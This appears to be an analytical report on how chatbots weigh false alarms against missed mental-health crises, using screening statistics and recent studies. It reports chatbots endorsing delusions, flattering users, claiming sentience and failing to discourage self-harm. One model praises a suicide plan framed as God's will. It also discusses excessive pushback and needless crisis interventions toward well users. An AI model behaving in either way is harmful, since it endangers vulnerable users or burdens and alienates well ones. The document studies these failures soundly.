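Anthropic's later post about its users' wellbeing doesn't mention the reminder, so it doesn't show whether the complaints had any effect. But it does acknowledge that the extra pushback Anthropic trained into Claude Haiku 4.5 "can sometimes feel excessive to the user". Anthropic reduced this tendency in Claude Opus 4.5, and thinks that's probably why Opus corrected course in only 10% of a set of older, possibly sycophantic conversations, compared with 37% for Haiku. Newer models have since replaced both, but the example shows a company accepting more missed corrections to reduce excessive pushback.

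OpenAI had similar trouble with GPT-4o, the model in most of the delusional conversations that Moore and colleagues studied. When OpenAI tried to replace it with GPT-5, users protested and the company brought it back. OpenAI then began rerouting sensitive GPT-4o conversations to GPT-5, and users complained about that too. Someone who has chosen a model and confides in it may feel judged when a different one answers. OpenAI still kept the rerouting and described it as a safety improvement in its October 2025 post.

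These posts are reliable about what the companies say they changed, but less reliable about whether the changes worked. Steven Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI until late 2024, warns that AI companies tend to publish material that reflects well on them (Raicu, *About Chatbot Psychosis*).

### Costs that nobody has measured

The most serious harm from a false alarm may come later, if the person learns to hide their experiences. Teenagers with psychosis already hide theirs from friends. In *I Didn't Want the Psychotic Thing to Get Out to Anyone*, 16-year-old Mona lets her classmates believe she was in hospital only for depression and anxiety. National Elf Service's *Stigma and discrimination in people at risk of psychosis*, a summary of a research review, reports that people at risk often preferred not to disclose psychosis because they expected a bad reaction.

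These studies don't show that hiding psychosis from classmates leads people to hide it from a doctor. But a user who gets a helpline number every time they mention hearing a voice could easily learn to stop mentioning it. If they later became ill, the earlier false alarms would have made the crisis harder to detect. Woodberry and colleagues cite studies in which stigma in people at risk is correlated with social withdrawal, avoidance of treatment and a higher risk of suicide.

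False alarms can also interrupt something the person values. Simon, the lawyer who found messages in candle wax, went on to win his case. If a chatbot had told him that night that he might be ill, he might have lost confidence in a revelation that seems to have helped him, or closed the chat. A poet who works from dreams and voices could get so many questions about her safety that she stops using the chatbot for her poems. The evidence for this harm is a few cases and a plausible argument.

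Human review and police involvement could do far more harm than an awkward reply. A stranger may read a confession, a prayer or an unfinished thriller. If the reviewer mistakes the thriller for a plan and calls the police, officers may arrive at the home of someone who has done nothing wrong. The studies of clinical labels don't cover this kind of harm. Because it could be severe, a developer should not assume that every false alarm does as little harm as an unnecessary gentle question.

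### What delay does to people who are ill

The first harm of a missed crisis is delayed treatment. *What is Minimally Adequate Treatment of Psychosis* cites an analysis of trials with more than 28,000 people in acute episodes of schizophrenia, in which antipsychotics improved symptoms, quality of life and everyday functioning more than placebo did. A person whose treatment is delayed goes without these benefits in the meantime, which is a harm even if they later catch up.

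Researchers disagree about whether delay also makes the illness worse in the long run. *The clinical significance of duration of untreated psychosis* (2020) reviewed 13 meta-analyses covering 25,657 patients. Patients who had waited longer for treatment had more severe symptoms at follow-up and about half the odds of remission. The researchers rated this evidence "highly suggestive", the second-highest of their five grades. They estimate that a four-week delay predicts symptoms more than 20% worse than a one-week delay does.

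Patients with a longer delay before first reaching a service also had 1.9 times the odds of having already harmed themselves. This evidence got the middle grade, "suggestive". The link suggests that some people harm themselves while they wait. It doesn't show that each week of delay is more dangerous than the last, because someone who has been ill for two years has had more time to harm themselves than someone who has been ill for a month.

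Lead-time bias could account for part of the link between delay and outcome. Suppose two women become psychotic on the same day, and one enters hospital after a month and the other after two years. If researchers assess each woman two years after her admission, the first will have been ill for about two years and the second for four. If the illness gets worse over time regardless of treatment, the second woman will look worse off, and the delay will seem to be the reason.

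Katherine Jonas and colleagues found signs of it in 287 people with schizophrenia whom they followed for 20 years, according to Psychiatric News' *More Studies on Duration of Untreated Psychosis Needed*. Patients declined whether the delay before treatment was long or short, but those with long delays declined mostly before their first hospital admission. The length of the delay did not predict how well they functioned in the long term. Jonas stressed that early treatment could still prevent harm in the meantime, since some participants had dropped out of school while untreated.

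Studies that try to change the delay avoid some of these problems. *Duration of Untreated Psychosis and Outcomes in First-Episode Psychosis* (Salazar de Pablo, Guinart and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 33 of them. Some tested early detection, such as publicity campaigns and workshops for teachers and doctors. Others tested early intervention, in which a team provides drugs, therapy and practical support soon after psychosis begins. The table gives the difference from ordinary care in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate.

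| Outcome | Early detection, on entering care | Early intervention, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.60 |
| Employment | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.43 |
| Negative symptoms | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.42 |
| Hospital admissions | 0.18 (not significant) | 0.34 |
| Everyday functioning | 0.28 | 0.18 |

Overall, the programmes shortened the delay by only 0.17 standard deviations. That may be an underestimate, because good detection also finds people who have been ill for years and would otherwise never have been treated. *Services to improve outcomes in severe mental disorders* describes a more successful programme, TIPS, which shortened the delay and still had effects on functioning ten years later.

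For a chatbot, the contrast in the table matters more than the dispute about long-term damage. Good care clearly helps people, but efforts to get them into it sooner have had modest results. A chatbot that suggests seeing a doctor is more like a publicity campaign than a treatment team, though it reaches someone at the moment they describe their symptoms. The chatbot's mistake therefore accounts for only part of the harm that follows a missed crisis, the part that a better reply would have prevented.

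### Suicide, violence and the lawsuits

Suicide is the strongest reason to fear a missed crisis. Bromet and colleagues found that about one in ten people with psychotic-like experiences had attempted suicide at some point. In the 2011 debate, supporters of the new diagnosis credited Norwegian efforts to recognise attenuated symptoms early with an overall fall in the suicide rate. Opponents pointed out that the Norwegian programme had reached the whole population through leaflets and family doctors, so it did not support diagnosing individuals. On either view, the programme suggests that reaching people earlier can save lives.

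There is less evidence on violence. NIMH states that treatment lowers the risk, but that doesn't show how often a chatbot's reply could have stopped an attack. The expected harm still matters, because the victim may be someone who never used the chatbot.

Lawsuits may show what a missed crisis looks like. Parents of teenagers who killed themselves have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. The seven suits that two legal groups filed against OpenAI in November 2025 included allegations of delusions as well as suicide.

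These are allegations, and lawyers choose the cases and excerpts that best support them. Like the complaints about Claude, they can't show how often something happens. They also combine different failures. If a chatbot fails to respond to a suicidal message, a lower threshold might help. If it tells a user that a delusion is true, the more direct remedy is to stop the chatbot from agreeing, which doesn't require anyone to decide whether the user is ill.

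### Whether the two costs can be compared

A false alarm mostly harms someone who is well, while a missed crisis harms someone who is ill or the people around them. A medium who is asked about her sleep gains nothing from the questions, even if the same questions save someone else's life. Some moral philosophers hold that no number of small annoyances can outweigh a death. On that view, developers should accept almost any number of gentle questions to prevent one suicide. Others think small harms do add up, especially across a service with more than a billion users.

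One way to compare the harm of a false alarm with that of a missed crisis is to ask what rule people would choose for a chatbot if they didn't know whether they would ever be in crisis. Each person would then be weighing two risks to themselves, which makes the comparison easier. Most would probably accept an occasional needless question for some protection. Far fewer would accept that a stranger might read their messages or send the police because of one odd remark.

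But false alarms do not affect all users equally. In the UNIQUE study, nearly half of the people who were well despite having psychotic-like experiences followed a non-traditional religion. If a chatbot treats such beliefs as warning signs, it will repeatedly ask these people needless questions that a conventional churchgoer may never get. They could reasonably reject a rule that most other users would accept. People with schizophrenia who are managing well could object too, since they may mention voices every day.

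A false alarm and a missed crisis can also harm the same person, as when someone learns from a false alarm to hide a later illness. The harm from a false alarm varies greatly with the response, which could be a question, a change of model or a visit from the police. Any formula for setting a threshold therefore needs a separate estimate for each response.

### Which way the law pushes companies

A family can sue over a death, and its lawyers can show the chat log to a jury. A user wrongly treated as delusional usually loses some dignity and an evening's work, which are hard to sue over. A company that worries more about lawsuits than complaints therefore has a reason to make its chatbot intervene too often. It may also prefer replies that look responsible in a transcript, such as a helpline number, to a patient conversation that might do more good but would be harder to defend.

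Other pressures work in the opposite direction. Users can leave, and their protests made OpenAI bring back GPT-4o. Many of them like sycophancy, so a company that wants to keep them has a commercial reason not to push back. Legal risk might even discourage companies from trying to detect crises, because a company that flagged a crisis and did nothing could look worse in court than one that never checked.

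The companies' behaviour so far fits a mixture of these pressures. OpenAI tightened its safeguards as the lawsuits accumulated, while Anthropic made one of its models less confrontational. OpenAI could be accepting some false positives out of legal caution, but it could equally be doing so because it believes a missed crisis is worse. It would be easier to tell which if companies published how many well people their safeguards interrupt and how many people in danger they reach.

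## How to set a threshold when crises are rare

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 700 in every million, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, as do 0.01% of messages. A classifier that checks a million people would therefore have about 700 such cases to catch and could raise false alarms about the other 999,300 people. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) calls high-risk situations rare but gives no new figure.

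### What the 0.07% measures

OpenAI's estimate depends on how accurately it detects these users, which the company doesn't report. If the system missed half of the true cases and flagged nobody by mistake, the real figure would be 0.14%. If it wrongly flagged seven in every 10,000 people who were well, it would produce the same 0.07% estimate even in a week when nobody was ill.

OpenAI warns that its estimates "may change materially" and that small differences in measurement can greatly affect such low numbers. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The estimate also covers "possible signs", and someone can show a possible sign of mania without being in a crisis.

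If the flagged users send as many messages as everyone else, the two percentages imply that only about one in seven of their messages shows any sign. A system that judges messages one at a time therefore has to detect something even rarer than a system that judges users does.

The same post reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time about whether a model's response was desirable. They were not judging whether the user was ill, so the figure does not measure detection accuracy.

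Mehta and colleagues studied the chat logs of people who reported delusional spirals. Three human raters decided whether each user message endorsed a delusion, and their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model did the same task. Of the messages it labelled delusional, 67% had the same label from most of the raters, and it found 80% of the messages that most of the raters had labelled delusional. If people who read the messages closely agree only moderately, there is no firm standard for checking a detector.

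### How many flags would be right

Suppose all the same that exactly 700 users in a million are in crisis. The share of flags that are right, or positive predictive value, then depends on the base rate *p*, the sensitivity *Se* and the specificity *Sp*. Of everyone the classifier checks, a share *p* × *Se* are in crisis and get a flag, and a share (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) get a flag without being in crisis. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the formula:

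positive predictive value = *p* × *Se* / [*p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)]

Realistic values of *Se* and *Sp* are available from Nelson, Wong and colleagues' *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025). They tested a crisis filter made by the health company Verily on messages created for the study and a second set from the chipmaker NVIDIA. They also tested OpenAI's general moderation tool. The table applies their results to a million users.

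| Filter and test messages | Sensitivity | Specificity | Crises caught | Crises missed | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter, Verily's messages | 99.0% | 99.2% | 693 | 7 | 7,994 | 8.0% |
| Verily's filter, NVIDIA's messages | 98.2% | 85.9% | 687 | 13 | 140,901 | 0.5% |
| OpenAI's tool, Verily's messages | 41.9% | 99.9% | 293 | 407 | 999 | 23% |

Verily's filter caught nearly every crisis in both sets of messages, but the share of its flags that were right was 16 times higher in one set than in the other. Almost all of that difference comes from specificity. When nearly everyone is well, a small change in how often the filter flags well people affects that share more than catching more of the 700 people in crisis would. For half its flags to be right, the filter would need a specificity of about 99.93%.

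OpenAI's tool has the highest share of correct flags because it flags so few messages, but it would miss more than half of the crises. In the Avon cohort, stricter markers likewise had higher predictive values but missed more people. The tool's advantage is also fragile, because its specificity was calculated from one false flag among 900 messages and fell to 89.9% on NVIDIA's messages.

The 8% figure is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the specificity of Verily's filter on Verily's own messages runs from 98.4% to 99.6%. Across that range, between 4% and 15% of its flags would be correct. To show that a filter wrongly flags fewer than seven in 10,000 well people, testers would have to run it on more than 4,000 harmless messages without a false flag.

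### What the filter study tested

Language models wrote Verily's 1,800 test messages. Half described a crisis, with 100 for each of nine categories, such as suicide, abuse and psychosis. Two clinicians labelled all the messages and agreed almost perfectly, perhaps because 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk outright, as in "I want to kill myself".

The 900 harmless messages covered topics such as appointments, billing, laboratory results and diet. The listed topics did not include religion, magic, conspiracy theories or fiction. The filter's specificity of 99.2% therefore shows that it can distinguish a suicidal message from a question about an insurance claim, but not how it would handle a message from a widow who hears her husband's voice or a remark about number plates.

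The NVIDIA messages were a harder test. They came from a collection about suicide and self-harm, so the harmless ones were probably closer in subject to the dangerous ones. That would explain why specificity dropped to 85.9%. Harmless odd beliefs could be just as hard for the filter to separate from psychosis, but neither set tested this.

An average specificity can hide a high rate of false alarms in a small group. If people with harmless odd beliefs, such as mediums, made up 1% of users, a filter could flag every one of them and its overall specificity would fall only from 99.2% to 98.2%. A company that looked only at the average might be satisfied with that filter.

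The high share of crisis messages in the test also makes the filter look more accurate than it would be in use. Half of Verily's messages described a crisis, so 99.2% of the filter's flags in the study were right, compared with 8% in the calculation for a million users. *AI Psychosis* (2026) also used balanced data. Its classifier of delusion-related language had a precision of 94% on Reddit posts drawn from a collection in which half the posts were delusion-related. If 0.07% of posts were delusion-related, its precision would be between 1% and 3%, depending on which of the study's accuracy figures is used.

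Nelson and colleagues tested single messages, but a user may send fifty in a week. If the filter had an independent 0.8% chance of wrongly flagging each one, then each week a third of the users who are well would get at least one false flag. In practice the errors would probably cluster among certain users. A filter that wrongly flags a medium's vocabulary once is likely to do it again, so fewer people would get false flags but some would get them repeatedly.

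Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that they used no real users' messages. They also calculated what share of flags would be right at lower base rates. At the lowest rate they considered, 0.5%, which is still about seven times OpenAI's estimate, only 38% of flags would be right on Verily's messages and 3.4% on NVIDIA's. They conclude that people should check the filter's alerts before anyone acts on them.

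*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones a language model had flagged for suicide risk or self-harm. They found six true cases. The model had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594.

That is a specificity of 99.2%, the same as Verily's filter had on Verily's messages, but 55% of the flags were right because the base rate in the sampled conversations was 1%. With the same accuracy and a base rate of 0.07%, about 8% of the flags would be right. Six cases are too few to establish the sensitivity, which could be as low as 54%. The researchers say that delusions and mania would need separate tests. Most of them work for the company that makes Ash.

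### How likely a crisis has to be

Whether 8% is good enough depends on what the chatbot does with a flag. Doctors face the same question when they must decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains a rule for this that Pauker and Kassirer devised in the 1970s.

Let *p* now stand for the probability that a particular user is in crisis. Let *B* be how much better off a person in crisis is with the intervention than without it, and *H* how much worse off a person who is not in crisis is. On average, intervening gains *p* × *B* and loses (1 − *p*) × *H*. The gain is larger when

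*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If intervening would harm a well person 1/99 as much as it would help a person in crisis, the chatbot should intervene whenever the probability of a crisis is above 1%. At a ratio of 1 to 9 the threshold is 10%, and at 1 to 1 it is 50%. Asking about sleep therefore needs a much lower threshold than sending the police.

*B* is the benefit of the intervention, which is usually much smaller than the harm of the crisis. Suppose a suicide is a million times worse than an unwanted helpline number, but showing the number prevents only one suicide per thousand suicidal people. The ratio of a false alarm's harm to *B* is then 1 to 1,000. People who argue that a death is so terrible that any false alarm is justified don't account for how often the intervention works.

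It can be easier to use the rule in reverse. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting from the probability, *p*, and calculating how many times worse doing too little must be than doing too much to justify acting. This ratio is (1 − *p*) / *p*, which is also the number of false flags for each correct one. It is about 11.5 for Verily's filter on Verily's own messages, and 205 with the results on NVIDIA's messages. A developer then has to decide only whether helping one person in crisis is worth bothering that many others.

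A company's existing threshold also implies a ratio between the harm of missing a crisis and the harm of a needless review, whether or not anyone chose that ratio. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He must think that missing a cancer is four times as bad as having an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a company that sends conversations to human reviewers at a 5% probability of crisis behaves as though catching one crisis were worth 19 needless intrusions.

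The ratio *H* / *B* can even change which filter is better. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* calculates a filter's "net benefit" by subtracting its false flags, each weighted by this ratio, from its correct ones. The table shows the net benefit for a million users, where one unit equals the benefit of helping one person in crisis.

| *H* to *B* | Threshold | Verily's filter, Verily's messages | Verily's filter, NVIDIA's messages | OpenAI's tool, Verily's messages |
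|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 1% | 612 | −736 | 283 |
| 1 to 9 | 10% | −195 | −14,968 | 182 |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | −7,301 | −140,214 | −706 |

A negative number means that doing nothing would be better than using the filter. At 1 to 99, Verily's filter does the most good on Verily's own messages, because an unnecessary intervention is counted as doing so little harm. At 1 to 9, OpenAI's tool is better, even though it misses 407 of the 700 crises. At 1 to 1, neither is worth using alone. If Verily's filter performed as it did on NVIDIA's messages, it would do more harm than good even at 1 to 99.

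These totals treat every flag alike, but many classifiers produce a score, and people just above the cutoff are less likely to be in crisis than the average flagged person. If half of the flagged users had a 15% chance of being in crisis and the other half had a 1% chance, the average would be 8%, but at a threshold of 5% the chatbot should act only on the higher-scoring half. This works only if the scores match real frequencies, so that about one in ten people with a score of 10% are in crisis, which is hard for a developer to check with so few confirmed cases.

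Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting. The rule assumes that the probability of the condition and the value of the outcome are separate, but the definition of a crisis already includes the likelihood of harm. If a developer takes *p* to be the chance that a user will be harmed, and then also reduces *B* because not everyone in crisis comes to harm, they count the same uncertainty twice.

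When crises are rare, a chatbot's designers can set the threshold by dividing the harm of an unnecessary crisis reply, relative to the harm of the crisis itself, by the share of crises the reply prevents. Suppose an unnecessary reply does one ten-thousandth as much harm as a suicide attempt, and replying prevents one attempt in twenty. The reply would then be worth giving whenever the risk of an attempt is above 0.2%.

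### Adding a second signal

Pauker and Kassirer's rule was meant for decisions in which no further information is available. A chatbot can usually get more by asking a question or looking at earlier messages. It can then use Bayes' rule to update the odds of a crisis, multiplying them by how many times more likely the new evidence is in a crisis than without one.

When Verily's filter flags one of Verily's own messages, the odds of a crisis are 693 to 7,994, or about 0.087, which is a probability of 8%. Suppose the user then says they have barely slept for five nights, and that this is ten times as likely in a crisis as otherwise. The odds rise to 0.87, a probability of 46%, which moves the user from below a 10% threshold to well above it.

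The factor of ten has to hold among people the filter has already flagged. Many of the well people it flags are probably upset, and upset people often sleep badly. So sleeplessness might be ten times as common among users in crisis as among users in general, but only three times as common among flagged users in crisis as among other flagged users. In that case, the probability rises from 8% to just 21%. If the filter flagged the message because it mentioned sleeplessness, the 8% already reflects that mention, and counting it again would be a mistake.

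A second positive result can add much less evidence than it would if the two tests were independent. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, analysed 1,309 patients who had the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 138 people with a positive first result, nine (6.5%) had cancer. A positive result was about nine times as likely in people with cancer, so a second one would have raised the probability to 39% if the tests had been independent. But of the 71 people who tested positive both times, only eight (11%) had cancer. Whatever caused a false positive the first time, such as bleeding from something other than cancer, was often still there the second time. The gap between 39% and 11% is wide, though the data included only ten cancers.

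Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. For *CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), clinicians labelled 600 Reddit posts for seven kinds of crisis, such as suicidal thoughts and domestic violence, though not psychosis. The best single model matched all of the clinicians' labels on 82% of posts, and a majority vote of GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 84.5%. If the three models' mistakes had been unrelated, the vote should have been right on about 90%. A company that asks three models to confirm a flag therefore gets much less evidence than three independent opinions would provide.

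Repeated flags in one conversation can also partly duplicate each other. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looked for risk factors in 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations. Depending on the factor, a reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to contain it if the previous reply had. Some of this clustering is informative, since risky conversations would contain more risk factors even if the detector's errors were independent. But a system that multiplied the odds of a crisis by ten for each flagged reply would put the probability near 100% for everyone who talked long enough about one strange subject. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* notes that repeating a weak test for a rare disease eventually gives a reliable answer, but only if the results are independent among people with the same disease status.

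The most useful second signal is one that is hard to predict from the first. If a user says that number plates carry orders, a second message about number plates adds little information. It is more useful to know whether the user has slept, gone to work or made a plan for tonight, because many people with the same belief would give a reassuring answer.

Earlier messages can supply this kind of evidence. One Ash user invented a code in which colours stood for levels of suicidal risk. When the user later mentioned only the colours, the separate safety classifier missed them, but the chatbot recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

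OpenAI now combines signals across conversations as well. In a May 2026 post, it describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of risk that a model writes and the company keeps for a limited time. OpenAI reports that in tests on difficult long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The work doesn't yet cover psychosis or mania.

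Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries, which suggests that the summaries rarely make everyday chats worse. But OpenAI gives no figure for how often a summary leads ChatGPT to treat a well person as dangerous. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in one could affect every later conversation that uses it, so an apparent second signal might only repeat the first error.

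### Screening in two stages

Checking everyone for a second signal would be slow and intrusive, so many screening programmes give everybody a quick test and then give a more careful one to those who test positive. Ash's safety classifier works this way. A fast model flags any message that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model then checks the flagged messages and discards most of the false alarms.

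Suppose a company applied a second test to the 8,687 users per million whom Verily's filter would flag, and the test had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% among those users. The test would keep 624 of the 693 correct flags and only 400 of the 7,994 false ones. The share of flags that were correct would rise from 8% to 61%, but missed crises would rise from 7 to 76 per million users.

With the second test, the company would avoid about 110 false alarms for each additional crisis it missed. By Pauker and Kassirer's rule, the test is worth using before any intervention whose benefit to a person in crisis is less than 110 times its harm to a well person. That almost certainly includes calling the police, but a gentle question might do so little harm relative to its benefit that the chatbot should just ask it.

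A second test can't recover anyone the first test missed, as Fanshawe and colleagues point out, so the first test has to be very sensitive. The second must also not discard too many true cases, and a question that looks sensible can fail badly at this. *The 'help' question doesn't help when screening for major depression* (Lombardo, Vaucher and colleagues, 2011) describes a study of 724 patients of doctors in Switzerland. The doctors asked two questions about low mood and loss of interest. If a patient said yes to either, the doctor asked whether they would like help with it.

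| | Two questions | With the "help" question |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.3% | 59.4% |
| Specificity | 65.0% | 88.2% |
| Positives who were depressed | 21.6% | 34.7% |
| Depressed patients missed | 6 of 69 | 28 of 69 |

The extra question removed 152 false alarms but led to 22 more depressed patients being missed, about one for every seven false alarms avoided. An earlier study had found almost no loss of sensitivity, so the size of the loss may depend on the patients. It could be larger for psychosis, because people who have lost insight have little reason to say they want help. A chatbot that dropped the subject whenever a user declined help would miss many of the people it most needed to reach. A user's answer is still useful for deciding what to offer them.

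Human reviewers can provide the second stage, but their number is limited. Verily's filter would send them about 8,700 users a week for every million, or 8.7 million a week for a service with a billion users. Ash's service is much smaller, but it had this problem too. Its researchers ran a language model over each conversation four times, and in September 2025 they counted a conversation as flagged if any one of the four runs flagged it. This flagged 576 of 10,000 conversations, and the researchers sent those that the safety classifier had missed to clinicians.

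The clinicians could not keep up, so in December the researchers required three flags out of four, and the number fell to 224. The change seems to have been safe. Among the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags, the review found no one at risk who had gone without crisis resources. But the researchers raised the cutoff to save the clinicians time, not because they had recalculated the harm of a false alarm or a missed crisis.

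## How often chatbots and classifiers err in each direction

Where a company should set a threshold depends on how often its models miss people in danger and how often they treat healthy people as ill. Since 2025, researchers have run several tests of how chatbots reply to delusional users, and nearly all these tests have measured misses, such as replies that endorse a delusion or ignore a suicide plan. There is much less evidence about false alarms, and most of it comes from models labelling text rather than replying to users.

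### How often chatbots endorse delusions

In 2025, Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues published psychosis-bench, an early test that simulated conversations with deluded users. They scored how far a reply confirmed a delusion, how far it enabled harm, and whether it directed the user to professional or other support. They found that many models confirmed the delusions.

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, used the same scores to test whether a delusion changes how a model responds to distress. They based 30 fictional people on 40 reported cases of delusions that chatbots had reinforced. A language model played each person in 16-turn conversations with six other models. The person began without distress, became mildly and then moderately distressed, and finally disclosed self-harm, suicidal thoughts or an intent to hurt someone.

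Each person appeared in two versions, one with distress but no delusion, and one with the same distress and a belief that the chatbot was conscious, that a bond with it could replace other people, or that God had given them a mission. The study's 4,200 conversations included some in which the models had extra instructions. Another language model scored the replies, and its safety scores agreed well with those of human raters.

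Without extra instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion, at least partly, in fewer than 5% of turns. Among the other four models, all open models that anyone can download, Llama-3.3-70B confirmed it in 41% of turns and the three smaller ones in 53–61%. The open models generally replied worst to religious delusions. The study did not include persecutory delusions, the kind that most clearly separated patients from well people in the UNIQUE study.

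These simulated users started new conversations. *DelusionEval* puts models in a harder position by using real logs from 18 of the harmed users whose chats Moore and colleagues collected. The researchers chose 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long. They gave each model the original log up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. They then went back to the original log for the next message instead of keeping the model's reply, so the model always continued a conversation in which another chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had been agreeing with the user. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes a similar technique and compares it to steering a ship that is already moving.

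The table shows how often some of the models behaved in three of the 16 ways that the researchers scored.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented itself as sentient | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
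| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |

Models differ widely, and newer ones are not always better. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo (18.5%). These rates don't generalise to ordinary users, or even to everything the 18 users wrote, because the researchers picked excerpts in which the original chatbot clearly showed the behaviour in question.

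That selection probably explains much of the gap between GPT-4o's 36.7% and the 85.4% in the original logs, most of which also came from GPT-4o. If researchers pick a chatbot's worst responses, its second attempts will usually look better. The original chats may also have involved saved memories or hidden instructions that encouraged agreement. In that case, the test understates how often the real product endorses delusions.

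Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5. It confirmed delusions in under 5% of turns with simulated users but endorsed them in 11.9% of its replies to the real logs. The studies used different scoring, but the earlier agreement in the logs may also have made Claude less likely to object. A developer who tested only new conversations could therefore underestimate the risk to someone who has been discussing a delusion for weeks.

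### How often chatbots fail to act on danger

Aquilina and colleagues' most worrying results come from the last four turns, when the user was in danger. The table shows the share of these turns in which each model directed the user to support.

| Model | Distress only | Distress with a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 71% |
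| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 49% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 42% | 12% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 6% |

These figures are averages across three schedules for how the distress could worsen. On the schedule that gave each phase equal time, OLMo's rate fell from 37.2% to 8.3%. For example, in the version without a delusion, the school principal wrote that the world would be better off without them, and OLMo suggested talking to a friend, a counsellor or a mental health professional. In the delusional version, the principal described a suicide plan as obedience to God, and OLMo praised the principal's faith and said that God was with them.

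OLMo could still detect distress in delusional conversations. When the researchers told the open models to rate the user's distress before replying, the models gave the highest rating to at least 88% of these last turns with a delusion and at least 93% of those without one. A company that tested only whether its model could detect distress would have missed the problem.

Aquilina and colleagues suspect that each time a model accepts a delusional premise, it becomes less likely to object later. In the delusional conversations, models did intervene less after a longer run of such acceptance (correlation −0.44). But this analysis combined all six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, which rarely confirmed delusions and nearly always intervened, so differences between models could account for part of the correlation.

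On the real logs, even GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in only 70.0% of its replies and violence in 51.0%. The study counts every scored reply in an excerpt, so some of the replies that did not discourage harm may have answered messages about something else. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The higher figure covers only conversations with that many earlier messages, which may have been more difficult from the start. A separate analysis that adjusted for the chatbot's earlier behaviour in the conversation found effects of a similar size. For every 100 messages added, delusional behaviour rose by about four percentage points and discouragement of harm fell by about four.

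### The product and the date

Researchers usually test models through an API because it lets software send the messages automatically. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) also had research assistants paste messages by hand into ChatGPT's website. A language model played the user in 14 scenarios, including vaccine conspiracies, psychosis, mania and amateur science. The researchers ran each scenario for 20 turns with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both on the website and through the API, for 56 conversations in total.

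The assistants graded every reply for four desirable behaviours, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help, and four undesirable ones, such as flattery and reinforcing a delusion. GPT-4o scored almost twice as high for undesirable behaviour through the API as on the website, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. A researcher who used only the API would have misjudged what website users saw.

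On the website, GPT-5 scored about a third as high as GPT-4o for undesirable behaviour, but it still flattered the user almost once per reply. Both models suggested help about equally often, GPT-4o mostly near the start of the conversation and GPT-5 mostly near the end. GPT-5's pattern is better for a user who gets worse during the conversation. The two graders agreed only moderately, so small differences between the versions mean little.

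Test results can depend as much on the date as on the interface. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much undesirable as desirable behaviour through the API. By early October, desirable behaviour was far more common. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an October 3 update to ChatGPT's default model that may explain the change.

*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen, Hamati and colleagues, *JAMA Psychiatry*, 2026) reports tests of three versions of ChatGPT, run on its website on August 28 and 29, 2025, before that update. The researchers wrote 79 prompts with psychotic content, based on an interview for assessing psychosis risk, and 79 ordinary prompts of similar length and style. Each version answered each prompt once. Clinicians who did not know which version had written a reply rated it completely appropriate, somewhat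 appropriate or completely inappropriate.

The psychotic prompts raised the odds of a worse rating 43-fold with the free version, 14-fold with GPT-4o and ninefold with GPT-5 Auto, the default for paying users. The ranges for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Auto overlap widely, and in Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, one of the researchers says they found no statistical difference between the two. The 26 in Dolan's title comes from a second analysis of the same data, which compared the versions with one another.

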